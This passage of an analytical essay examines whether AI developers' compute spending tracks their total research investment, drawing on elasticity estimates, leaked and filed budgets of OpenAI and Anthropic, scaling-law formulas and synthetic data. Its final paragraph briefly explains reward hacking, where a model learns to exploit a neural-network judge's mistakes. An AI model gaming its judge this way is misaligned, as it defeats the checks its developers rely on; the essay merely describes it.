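The weakest data are for research compute, which developers rarely publish. Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every developer in every year because *The Information*, a technology news site, had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. They call this their coarsest variable and warn that if the ratio has changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong and the frontier-experiment estimate "could be badly wrong".

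The defense of compute as a proxy depends on research compute rising in step with the training compute that forecasters observe. The study assumes this, so it can't provide evidence for it. In the raw-compute version, the estimated elasticity (σ) of 2.58 measures how fast training compute per employee grew as prices changed. At that elasticity, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute goes with a 380-fold rise in compute per employee. If research compute per employee rose only tenfold over the same period, 38 times less than training compute, σ would be 1.

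The effect on the frontier-experiment version is greater. If K is always a third of T, the number of frontier experiments never changes. Substituting T/3 for K puts training compute on both sides of the equation and leaves only headcount to explain. The estimate of −0.10 then means only that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount hardly responded to the relative price of compute. It contains no information about how much compute developers used for experiments.

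The ratio is also disputed for the one company and year it comes from. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That puts the ratio of research to training compute at nine to one instead of one to three, although the two sources may define research and training differently. An error of the same factor every year would not affect σ. But when estimates for a single year differ by a factor of 27, it is hard to be confident about how the ratio has changed over a decade.

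Training compute has a similar problem. A commenter on an earlier version of the study calculated that its method implied research compute worth about $30 million for OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 together, although OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that an undercount does not bias σ if its size is unrelated to the relative price of compute. That is correct, but if the undercount grew as developers became more secretive, it would be related to that price, because compute was getting cheaper over the same years.

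### How stable the estimates are

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different subsets of the data and different methods.

| Variation | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in price | 2.77 | 0.13 |
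| Adjusted compute price | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the frontier-experiment version, where σ stays near or below zero. But in the raw-compute version, the estimate in the last row is 0.89, on the other side of 1 from the rest. With a standard error of about 0.1, the true value could easily be 1, which would make compute spending a nearly exact proxy. Even at 0.89, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute would lower the ratio of compute spending to staff spending by only about a fifth.

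The adjustment came from another comment on the earlier version. Better algorithms let a developer run more experiments with the same FLOP, so the price of useful research compute has fallen faster than the price of a FLOP. Whitfill and Wu assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months and lowered the price of compute accordingly. But better algorithms also increase the quantity of useful compute, and the equation they gave in reply to the comment adjusts only the price. Suppose a FLOP gets ten times cheaper relative to wages, FLOP per employee rise 380-fold, and algorithms become ten times more efficient. The price of useful compute then falls 100-fold and its quantity per employee rises 3,800-fold, which gives a σ of about 1.8. Adjusting only the price gives 1.3. Adjusting both moves an estimate above 1 closer to 1 but can't push it below 1, so the estimate of 0.89 is weak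 evidence for a stable share.

Nobody seems to have produced a better estimate since. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 findings inconclusive. A month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cited the study only for the possibility that experimental compute strongly complements research labor.

### What budgets can reveal

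A few months before the study, Davidson had discussed the same elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Critics at Epoch AI had argued that a software-only singularity would soon stall for lack of hardware, citing the estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing.

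In the constant-elasticity function with σ below 1, output approaches a ceiling if a developer keeps adding one input while the other stays fixed. Davidson calculated that if compute and staff start with equal weight, a σ of about 0.7 puts the ceiling at roughly six times the current speed of progress. The function treats both inputs alike, so the same ceiling applies to a developer that adds compute without adding staff. Even with a million times the compute, its research could go at most about six times faster, and a forecaster who assumed that staff had kept pace would greatly overestimate progress.

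Davidson gave several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research than in factories. Most estimates measure what happens within about a year, and longer-run estimates tend to be closer to 1. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms can't make good use of a sudden abundance of one input at first, but later invent methods that suit the new mix. If so, budget shares should be more stable over the decades that a forecast covers than over a year or two. The factory estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, and Davidson calls it "truly heroic" to extrapolate from them to changes of many orders of magnitude.

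He thought the most likely range corresponded to a σ between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute spending would be a good proxy. At its lower end, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute would lower the ratio of compute spending to staff spending by about a third, and a hundredfold fall would lower it by a little over half.

One commenter thought that history had ruled out strong complementarity between compute and labor. The compute available for AI experiments had varied by about eight orders of magnitude over 13 years, while human labor on leading AI research had varied by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labor should have become a severe bottleneck long ago. Developers should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, but the commenter thought this clearly had not happened.

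The budget argument follows from the equation for rK/wH, which implies that if σ is below 1, compute's share of spending falls as compute gets cheaper. The argument from quantities is weaker by itself. As another participant pointed out, the relative price of compute had also changed by many orders of magnitude, so the ratio of compute to labor should have changed too unless they were perfect complements. Estimating σ requires comparing the change in the ratio with the change in the price.

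Davidson accepted the objection for the simple model, and said it moved him further towards an elasticity above 0.83. But he thought it was weaker if the relevant input was the number of near-frontier experiments, such as runs that use 1% of the compute of the largest training run. The number of these that a developer can afford has not grown by orders of magnitude, and he guessed it had shrunk a little. Developers then have to spend much more on compute just to keep running the same number, so strong complementarity would produce a rising compute share. He guessed that effective research labor had grown about tenfold in a decade, after allowing for lower average quality and duplicated work. With σ at about 0.7, a tenfold rise in labor would still make research about 2.4 times as fast, although the fixed number of experiments would limit the gain.

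The same ambiguity split Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, so we can't tell from a rising compute share whether compute and staff are substitutes or complements. Davidson's reply also seems to conflict with his Forethought essay, where he argued that near-frontier experiments can't be a tight bottleneck because the number that developers could run had fallen for ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. But whether compute and staff are substitutes or complements, growth in compute spending overstates growth in total spending if compute's share really is rising.

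The commenter also asked Davidson to imagine a company with all of OpenAI's resources, but with employees whose brains ran ten times slower and whose best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median one. Such a company would surely make much slower progress, so it would be odd if faster and better staff than OpenAI's made almost no difference. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier model. On that model, the slow company would have no use for more compute, since its staff could not set up enough experiments to use what they had. He found that implausible, because the company could still automate searches over network designs or run all its experiments at full scale. If he is right, extra compute remains useful even when staff are very scarce, which has to be true for forecasts based only on FLOP to work.

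All these inferences assume that developers pay market prices and choose the cheapest mix of inputs, so that their budgets reflect what each input is worth to them. A commenter on an earlier version of Whitfill and Wu's paper doubted this. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. If spending shares equal output elasticities, as the shortcut assumes, Anthropic should then spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. He thought it spent about 0.28 times as much, roughly a ninth of the predicted ratio. Whitfill answered with reported figures for OpenAI in 2024 of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. That ratio, 0.7, would still be less than a third of the predicted one if the same guesses applied to OpenAI.

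The commenter suggested several reasons why budgets might mislead. Some of the compute came through partnerships such as Amazon's investment in Anthropic, perhaps not at market prices. Employees received much of their pay in shares whose value had grown hundreds of times over. The main cost of hiring might be the time spent training and managing new people rather than their wages. Companies might also have bought compute to earn revenue or to stockpile it for later. Whitfill agreed that costs of this kind could bias the estimate of σ.

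If budgets are unreliable evidence, researchers could measure substitution directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. Differences between the groups could not come from wages, share prices or partnerships. But only someone who can afford a frontier training run can test whether an improvement found with a small budget still works at that scale.

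## What laboratories spend on compute, staff and data

The correlation claim is about budgets, so it can be tested against company accounts, even though budgets may be a poor guide to what each input is worth. For years the evidence was mostly leaks. In October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes the prospectus as the clearest view yet of how developers pay for the most advanced models.

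### Which compute

A forecaster who wants to use compute as a proxy has to choose among four totals:

- the final training run, which produces the model that a developer releases
- R&D compute, which adds experiments and models that the developer never releases
- a company's whole compute, which adds inference, meaning the running of finished models for customers
- the world's stock of AI chips

These totals can diverge a lot, even within one year. In 2025, OpenAI's flagship training run probably got smaller, while its R&D compute, its total compute and the world's stock of compute all grew at quite different rates.

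OpenAI historically trained each whole-numbered GPT model with about 100 times the compute of the one before. If GPT-5 had followed this pattern, its main training stage would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than even its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

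In Epoch's explanation, a model first learns to predict a huge amount of text (pre-training), and the developer then trains it further on particular skills and behavior (post-training). Most developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training techniques for "reasoning models" that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling the first costs another $400 million and tripling the second costs another $4 million. Epoch estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and still get the same performance, so a $202 million run could shrink to $22 million.

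Over the same period, OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose by about 80%, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who used the final run as a proxy for OpenAI's investment would have concluded that investment had fallen.

Epoch expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale up reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. After that, developers couldn't keep scaling post-training so quickly without increasing the total compute of the training run. Epoch therefore thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

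GPT-5 wasn't an isolated case. In the two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4, most of the best models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The training compute of the most compute-intensive models grew about fivefold a year, or 56-fold over the same period. Forecasters usually cite this faster growth rate, but it describes the biggest models, which were often not the best. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

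The world's stock of chips is too broad a measure of the leading laboratories' compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, people running openly published models, and systems for images, biology and robotics. Google and Meta also use many of their chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

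Data center ownership is also a poor guide to which laboratory uses the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. In 2026, xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which should be counted as Anthropic's compute rather than xAI's.

### OpenAI's leaked figures

Forecasters usually know the final training run best, so they need to know how its compute relates to R&D compute. Leaked figures for OpenAI in 2024 help establish this relationship and explain much of the disagreement over the ratio of research to training compute. Whitfill and Wu set that ratio at one to three, while Cunningham and colleagues' source put it at nine to one.

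According to press reports based on investor documents, OpenAI spent $3 billion on "training compute" in 2024, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on "research compute". The research figure was amortized, meaning the cost was spread over several years of accounts, so OpenAI would have spent more than $1 billion on research compute that year. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and estimated the full amount at $2 billion. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, Epoch added the two together to get $5 billion of R&D compute.

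Epoch then estimated that the final training runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million. If that's roughly right, most of the $3 billion for "training" did not go to final runs of released models. The one-to-three ratio divides amortized research spending by everything OpenAI called training, while the nine-to-one ratio divides everything except the final runs by the final runs, so both can be accurate for the same budget. But multiplying the compute of a final run by a third to get research compute, as Whitfill and Wu did, gives a figure that is far too low.

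The estimate for final runs is rough. Epoch's inputs for GPT-4.5 were a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, and even the higher one would leave most of the $5 billion for experiments and unreleased models. The investor documents also date from September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter of that year.

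The figures also weaken Whitfill's reply to the critic who doubted that budgets reflect what staff are worth. Whitfill compared OpenAI's $700 million in salaries with $1 billion of research compute. Using Epoch's $4.5 billion for everything except final runs, the ratio of salaries to compute falls from 0.7 to about 0.16. This makes the mismatch between spending and value much larger for anyone who guesses, as the critic did, that extra researchers would add more to output than extra chips.

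Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Both companies disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final training runs from the FLOP of its released models and compared that cost with the disclosed spending.

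| Developer | R&D compute spending | Final runs as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, last quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If every developer spent a tenth of its R&D compute on final runs every year, a forecaster could estimate total R&D compute by multiplying the compute for final runs by ten. The actual shares are roughly similar, although OpenAI's budget was 23 to 35 times larger than the others'. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is about 12%.

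The table covers only one period for each company, so it doesn't show whether the share is stable over time, and the GPT-5 case suggests it isn't. The figures are also in dollars rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, because of gaps between runs and failed jobs. A dollar therefore buys fewer FLOP in experiments than in final training, and the ratio of experiments to final training is lower in FLOP than in dollars.

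### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's filing covers inference and research together because the company runs its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose the split. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated the split by subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and an upper estimate for free users. An amended filing on 2 November added the third quarter. The following table compares these figures with OpenAI's.

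| Measure | Before | After | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips in H100-equivalents, end of 2024 to end of 2025 | about 7 million | about 20 million | × 3 | Epoch AI estimate |
| OpenAI's compute in H100-equivalents, same dates | 386,000 | 1.74 million | × 4.5 | Epoch AI estimate from disclosed power capacity |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2024 to 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16 billion | × 2.4 | Leaks and press reports |
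| OpenAI's R&D compute spending, 2024 to 2025 | $5 billion | $9 billion | × 1.8 | Leaks, partly projections |
| R&D share of OpenAI's compute spending | 74% | 56% | | Calculated from the leaks |
| Anthropic's compute spending, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | × 3.8 | Company filing |
| Anthropic's R&D compute spending, same periods | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | × 4.9 | Tom's Hardware estimate |
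| R&D share of Anthropic's compute spending | 52% | 66% | | Calculated from that estimate |
| Compute's share of Anthropic's operating costs, same periods | 71% | 53% | | Calculated from the filing |
| Anthropic's compute spending, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | $2.1 billion | $9.9 billion | × 4.8 | Company filing |
| Anthropic's staff costs, same quarters | $0.49 billion | $1.71 billion | × 3.5 | Company filing |
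| Anthropic's headcount, September 2025 to September 2026 | about 2,000 | about 5,300 | × 2.7 | Company filing |

OpenAI devoted a smaller share of its compute to R&D as its products grew, while Anthropic devoted a larger share. An estimate based only on total compute spending would have overstated the growth of OpenAI's R&D compute and understated the growth of Anthropic's. Anthropic has said that customers want more compute than it has, so the low share it uses to serve them may partly reflect a shortage of chips.

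Anthropic's combined spending on compute and staff rose 4.6-fold in a year, from about $2.5 billion to $11.6 billion. Compute spending alone rose 4.8-fold, so a forecaster who used it as a proxy for combined spending would have overestimated the increase by only about 5%. The staff figures come from TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026), and the third-quarter compute figure comes from The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

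This result is weaker than it seems because compute already made up more than four-fifths of the sum, so the two were almost bound to move together. Compute would have tracked the sum almost as closely if Anthropic had hired nobody. It tracked staff numbers much less closely. Headcount rose 2.7-fold, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), so compute spending per employee rose by nearly 80%.

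Compute's share of research spending is closer to what theorists have assumed. Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute accounts for about 67% of AI research spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on R&D compute and about $3.1 billion on staff, which puts compute at 66% of the combined total. The match is partly a coincidence, because the $3.1 billion covers every employee, including those in sales. If only half of staff costs were for research, compute's share would be 79%. The leaked figures for OpenAI in 2024 give 88%, but their staff costs include only salaries.

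Pay in shares can exceed salaries. It made up about $1.1 billion of Anthropic's $1.71 billion in staff costs in the third quarter. Compute spending was about 6 times staff costs if pay in shares is included and about 16 times if it is excluded. The accounting value of this pay depends on the company's value, so staff costs can rise without the company hiring anyone or paying out more cash.

The ratio of compute to staff spending is also unstable from one quarter to the next. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $11.56 billion, or $2.08 for every dollar of compute. This implies that it spent about $5.6 billion on compute, three times its staff costs. In the third quarter, compute spending rose to $9.9 billion and staff costs fell slightly, so the ratio nearly doubled. The best mix of chips and researchers is unlikely to have changed that much in one quarter.

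*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company swung back to an operating loss. Anthropic attributes its higher costs to $5 billion of compute that it secured through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts. Part of the jump in compute spending therefore came from higher prices, not more FLOP. Across the wider market, the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, Epoch AI reported in May. Forecasters usually assume that a dollar buys more FLOP each year, which may be true over a decade but was not true for those renting chips that spring.

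Timing adds another distortion. Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance, and by September 2026 it had committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Its quarterly compute bill therefore depends partly on what its managers expected more than a year earlier.

Compute's share of all operating costs fell from 71% in the first half of 2025 to 53% in the first half of 2026, even though compute spending nearly quadrupled. Much of the fall came from selling costs, with partner fees and marketing taking about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026. These costs are part of the company's total spending but do little to improve the next model, so a fall in compute's share that comes from them shouldn't worry a forecaster much. If compute is a proxy for "total investment", that term has to mean investment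 in research, which companies don't report in one place.

### Data has no line in the accounts

The defense also depends on spending on data moving with compute, but the accounts give almost no evidence on this. Epoch AI sorts the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into R&D compute, other compute, staff, and everything else. Anthropic's main costs are serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. Neither breakdown has a line for the people who write or grade training examples, or for the simulated environments in which models practice tasks. No one can tell from these categories whether spending on data has grown ten times as fast as compute or not at all.

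The GPT-5 case gives some indirect evidence. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI didn't scale up post-training to the size of GPT-4.5 because this would have required many more experiments and high-quality data that takes time to design and collect. It thinks OpenAI scaled as far as it could with the data, time and experimental compute it had. Epoch also suggests that the speed at which developers can build environments limits how fast post-training can grow.

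If Epoch is right, data fell behind compute at OpenAI in 2025, and the shortage affected which model the company built. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was growing by about 80% a year, but by Epoch's account the company couldn't use as much of that compute on the final training run as it wanted. This is an inference from outside the company, and a shortage of time would also explain much of it. Still, critics have this kind of case in mind when they say that compute-based forecasts leave out data.

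### Companies with plenty of one input

Meta comes closest to being a developer with plenty of compute but too little of something else. At the end of 2025, it owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented. It had trained Llama 4 Behemoth with more than three times GPT-4's compute, but the model did not clearly outperform competitors' best models. Meta changed course in late 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers very large pay packages.

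An economist would expect a company with idle chips and too few good researchers to do something like this, and the episode suggests that Meta, at least, didn't think more compute could replace good researchers. A company can get into that position without planning to. Meta had bought many of its chips for the systems that recommend posts and target advertisements, so its stock of chips had never been part of a research budget.

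There are several reasons not to read too much into Meta's case. Outside estimates suggest that only about half of Meta's compute went to frontier AI in mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Meta's AI division had about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval 0.6 to 1.6 million), probably less than OpenAI had. Meta also promised its new researchers "industry-leading levels of compute" and signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so its compute and staff rose together once it decided to compete. And if Meta hires a researcher from a rival at several times the old salary, the industry spends more on staff but has no more researchers.

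By one outside estimate, the Chinese developer DeepSeek pre-trained the May 2025 version of its R1 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 100 to 200 times less than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5. A year later, Epoch AI described openly published models like DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". If compute measured each company's total investment in its models, and investment determined quality, DeepSeek should have been much further behind.

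Part of the explanation is that a model costs more than its final training run. If DeepSeek's final runs took between 10% and 23% of its R&D compute, as they did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, its total R&D compute was four to ten times what those runs used. But the same correction applies to OpenAI, so it doesn't close the gap.

A better explanation is that followers can use what leaders have learned. A leader has to try many research directions at scale to find the few that work. A follower can read published papers, hear rumors, or simply learn that something is possible, and then concentrate on what works. It can also train on the output of a leader's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude this way, more than DeepSeek did.

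Denain and Wu reasoned that companies catching up to the leaders should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, and they don't think three companies are enough to settle the question. Whatever that share is, if ideas leak from one developer to another, a follower's results depend partly on the leader's compute. Comparing each company's results with only its own compute will then make compute look less important than it is.

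Compute may work as a proxy for the frontier over time even though it works badly for comparing companies at one moment. Anthropic, for example, spent only a little over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in both 2024 and 2025, yet Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's models consistently outperformed OpenAI's at coding before GPT-5. At the end of 2025, the best-equipped of the five leading developers had less than three times the compute of the fifth. Better ideas, better data or a sharper focus on one market could easily make up for a threefold difference. The uncertainty in the estimates is about as large, since Google DeepMind's compute could have been anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

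OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. An advantage large enough to change the ranking of five companies would be small compared with that growth. Compute-centric forecasts estimate when someone will first reach a given ability, so it matters far more that compute tracks total investment over time than that it does so across companies.

The evidence over time is thin, though. It consists of three year-end figures for OpenAI's power capacity, some leaked budgets, and less than two years of Anthropic's accounts. All of it comes from a boom in which investors gave developers more money for everything at once, so almost any input would look like a decent proxy for the others. The data include no year in which a leading developer's compute shrank while its staff stayed, or the reverse. Such years would show how closely the inputs are linked.

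Even a perfect proxy for investment would miss a developer's decision not to use what it has bought. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Its compute spending still rose in every quarter of 2026 for which it has published accounts. A company that shares its chips across all its work can move them from training to serving customers, so the delay may not show up in its compute spending. A forecaster who expects more such delays has to add them to the model separately.

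## Whether compute can buy data

Company accounts don't show what developers spend on data, so a forecaster who counts only compute has to assume that developers can make up for missing data with more compute. Barnett gave two reasons to expect this. Developers need less data per FLOP as they scale up, and they can use compute to make more data if they run short.

### Why the need for data grows more slowly

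A language model learns from tokens, and training on one token takes about six FLOP per parameter. Training compute is therefore roughly:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that to get the lowest error from a given amount of compute, a developer should increase the number of parameters and the number of training tokens at the same rate. A developer with 100 times the compute should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens. The number of tokens needed therefore grows with the square root of compute, and Barnett concluded in his Epoch AI article that compute would generally be a tighter constraint than data.

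That doesn't follow from demand alone, because the supply of text hardly grows. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that pre-training compute grows fourfold a year and web text grows 3%. Under the square-root rule, that growth in compute requires twice as much text every year. Barnett's case therefore depends on how much unused text is left. He cited an estimate that low-quality internet text could sustain the growth of datasets until at least 2030 and possibly 2050. High-quality text is scarcer. Datology AI, which sells help with training data, says developers began to hit a "data wall" once their datasets reached trillions of tokens.

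The square-root rule also leaves out the cost of running the finished model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates that a developer who expects heavy use should train a much smaller model on much more text, with hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, and according to Kim and colleagues, some developers now use about 2,000. If a developer keeps its model small and uses all its extra compute to train on more text, the amount of text it needs grows as fast as its compute, or fourfold a year.

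### What compute achieves without more data

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for a model's prediction error, or loss:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict text. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training data. They published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed that these fit the original data badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and got:

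**L = 1.8172 + 482/N^0.3478 + 2,085/D^0.3658**

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their findings, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. This gives a size term of 0.0815, a data term of 0.0752 and a loss of 1.974. If the developer gets ten times the compute but no new text, and uses it to train a model ten times as large, the size term falls to 0.0366, the data term stays the same, and the loss is 1.929. If the developer could instead increase parameters and text by a factor of 3.2 each, the loss would be 1.921.

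| Compute | Loss with the same text | Loss with balanced growth |
|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| × 10 | 1.929 | 1.921 |
| × 100 | 1.909 | 1.886 |
| × 1,000 | 1.900 | 1.863 |
| Unlimited | 1.892 | 1.817 |

With the text held fixed, the first tenfold increase in compute brings 85% of the improvement that balanced growth would bring, so a forecaster would hardly notice the missing data at first. The third tenfold increase brings only about 40%. However much compute is added, the loss can't fall below 1.892, which is E plus the data term. Balanced growth reaches that level with about 60 times the compute and eight times the text. With the originally published constants, which are less favorable to compute, even the first tenfold increase brings only 63% of the balanced gain.

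The formula also gives the extra compute needed to make up for less data. To match Chinchilla's loss with half the text, a developer needs about 22% more compute. With a quarter of the text it needs 3.7 times the compute, and with an eighth, no amount of compute is enough.

Developers who now use 2,000 tokens per parameter could spend 100 times the compute on the same text before they reached Chinchilla's ratio of 20. If compute grew fourfold a year, that would take a little over three years. But the model would be 100 times larger, and each token it produced would cost about 100 times as much.

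The middle column of the table is probably too optimistic beyond the first row or two. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because some of these had losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar compute. Chinchilla trained on the same text with 100 times the compute would have 0.2 tokens per parameter.

### Getting more out of the same text

Kim and colleagues tested this situation by training on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With standard training, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger models overfitted, meaning they learned peculiarities of their training text that didn't help them predict other text.

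Penalizing large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than usual solved this problem. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, toward an estimated floor of 3.43 for a single model. Averaging the predictions of three separately trained models, each with 300 million parameters, brought loss below that floor. With better settings, the floor for averaged models was 3.27. Kim and colleagues estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best combination of methods.

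So the floor in the formula applies to one way of training. But compute alone did not lower it, because someone first had to find a method that could use the extra compute.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) claims a tenfold saving in data from a group of models trained on 100 million tokens. The models had 18 billion parameters in total, 3,600 times the number Chinchilla's ratio gives for that much text. Both experiments used thousands of times less text than Chinchilla. Kim and colleagues' projections suggest that their savings would persist with more text, but they haven't tested this anywhere near the scale of a leading model.

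### Text that models write

Developers can also use compute to produce new text. The simplest method is to have a model rephrase existing documents. Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, gives the example of a sentence about California's electricity supply in 2019, which is rephrased with different wording and structure but the same state, year and amounts. In one experiment he cites, 85 billion rephrased tokens were about as useful as 300 billion ordinary ones. Nemotron-CC, a pre-training dataset, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic.

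Rephrasing still requires a source document and adds no facts. It helps a model learn more from each token, so it is closer to Kim and colleagues' methods than to a new supply of knowledge.

*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a post on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that developers of open models should use most of their compute to select, rephrase and generate text. It claims that good data work makes training six to nine times as efficient. By that figure, a developer that trained with a fifth of its compute would do as well as if it had skipped the data work and trained with 1.2 to 1.8 times its total compute. That is a modest gain for a single model, but the developer can reuse the data for later models.

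The results are worse when a model writes freely and the next model learns from its output unchecked. Hyperdimensional's *Synthetic Data in AI* compares this to photographing a computer screen with a phone. Models trained on too much of this data can produce repetitive or poor text because they lose the patterns in the original data. Researchers call this model collapse. *On AI Scaling* argues that synthetic data becomes more informative only when outside information is applied to it, for instance when people filter it for quality. A stricter filter makes each remaining example more informative but leaves fewer of them.

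Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, told Semafor that his team used highly tailored synthetic data and had other models filter and check it. But a model can only catch errors it recognizes, so this works best when the checking model is better than the one that wrote the data, or when checking is easier than writing.

Trent Kannegieter raised the question of data quality in a review of Davidson's framework, which has no term for it. Davidson agreed with the general direction of the criticism but replied that synthetic data might ultimately be better than random internet text. Kannegieter answered that it would still be difficult to make each synthetic example true to the world and to get the right mix of cases across the whole collection.

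Davidson's standard is low, since a good model can already write more clearly than much of the internet. Filters can help with Kannegieter's first obstacle but less with the second, because they can't restore rare cases that the model never wrote. So synthetic text could be better than web text on average and still be a poor guide to unusual situations.

### Self-play and reinforcement learning

In a few fields, a simple set of rules can check everything a model does. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without any records of human games. Because the rules of Go determine who wins, DeepMind could fully replace human data by using compute to generate as many correctly labeled games as it wanted.

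Developers of language models do something similar with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Compute produces the attempts, but the problems and a way to judge success have to come from elsewhere. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often judge an attempt by comparing the answer with a known solution, running the code, or checking a formal proof.

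Elsewhere, developers may need a second neural network as the judge, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided such judges when training its R1-Zero model for this reason, according to a passage of its paper quoted in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a discussion thread.

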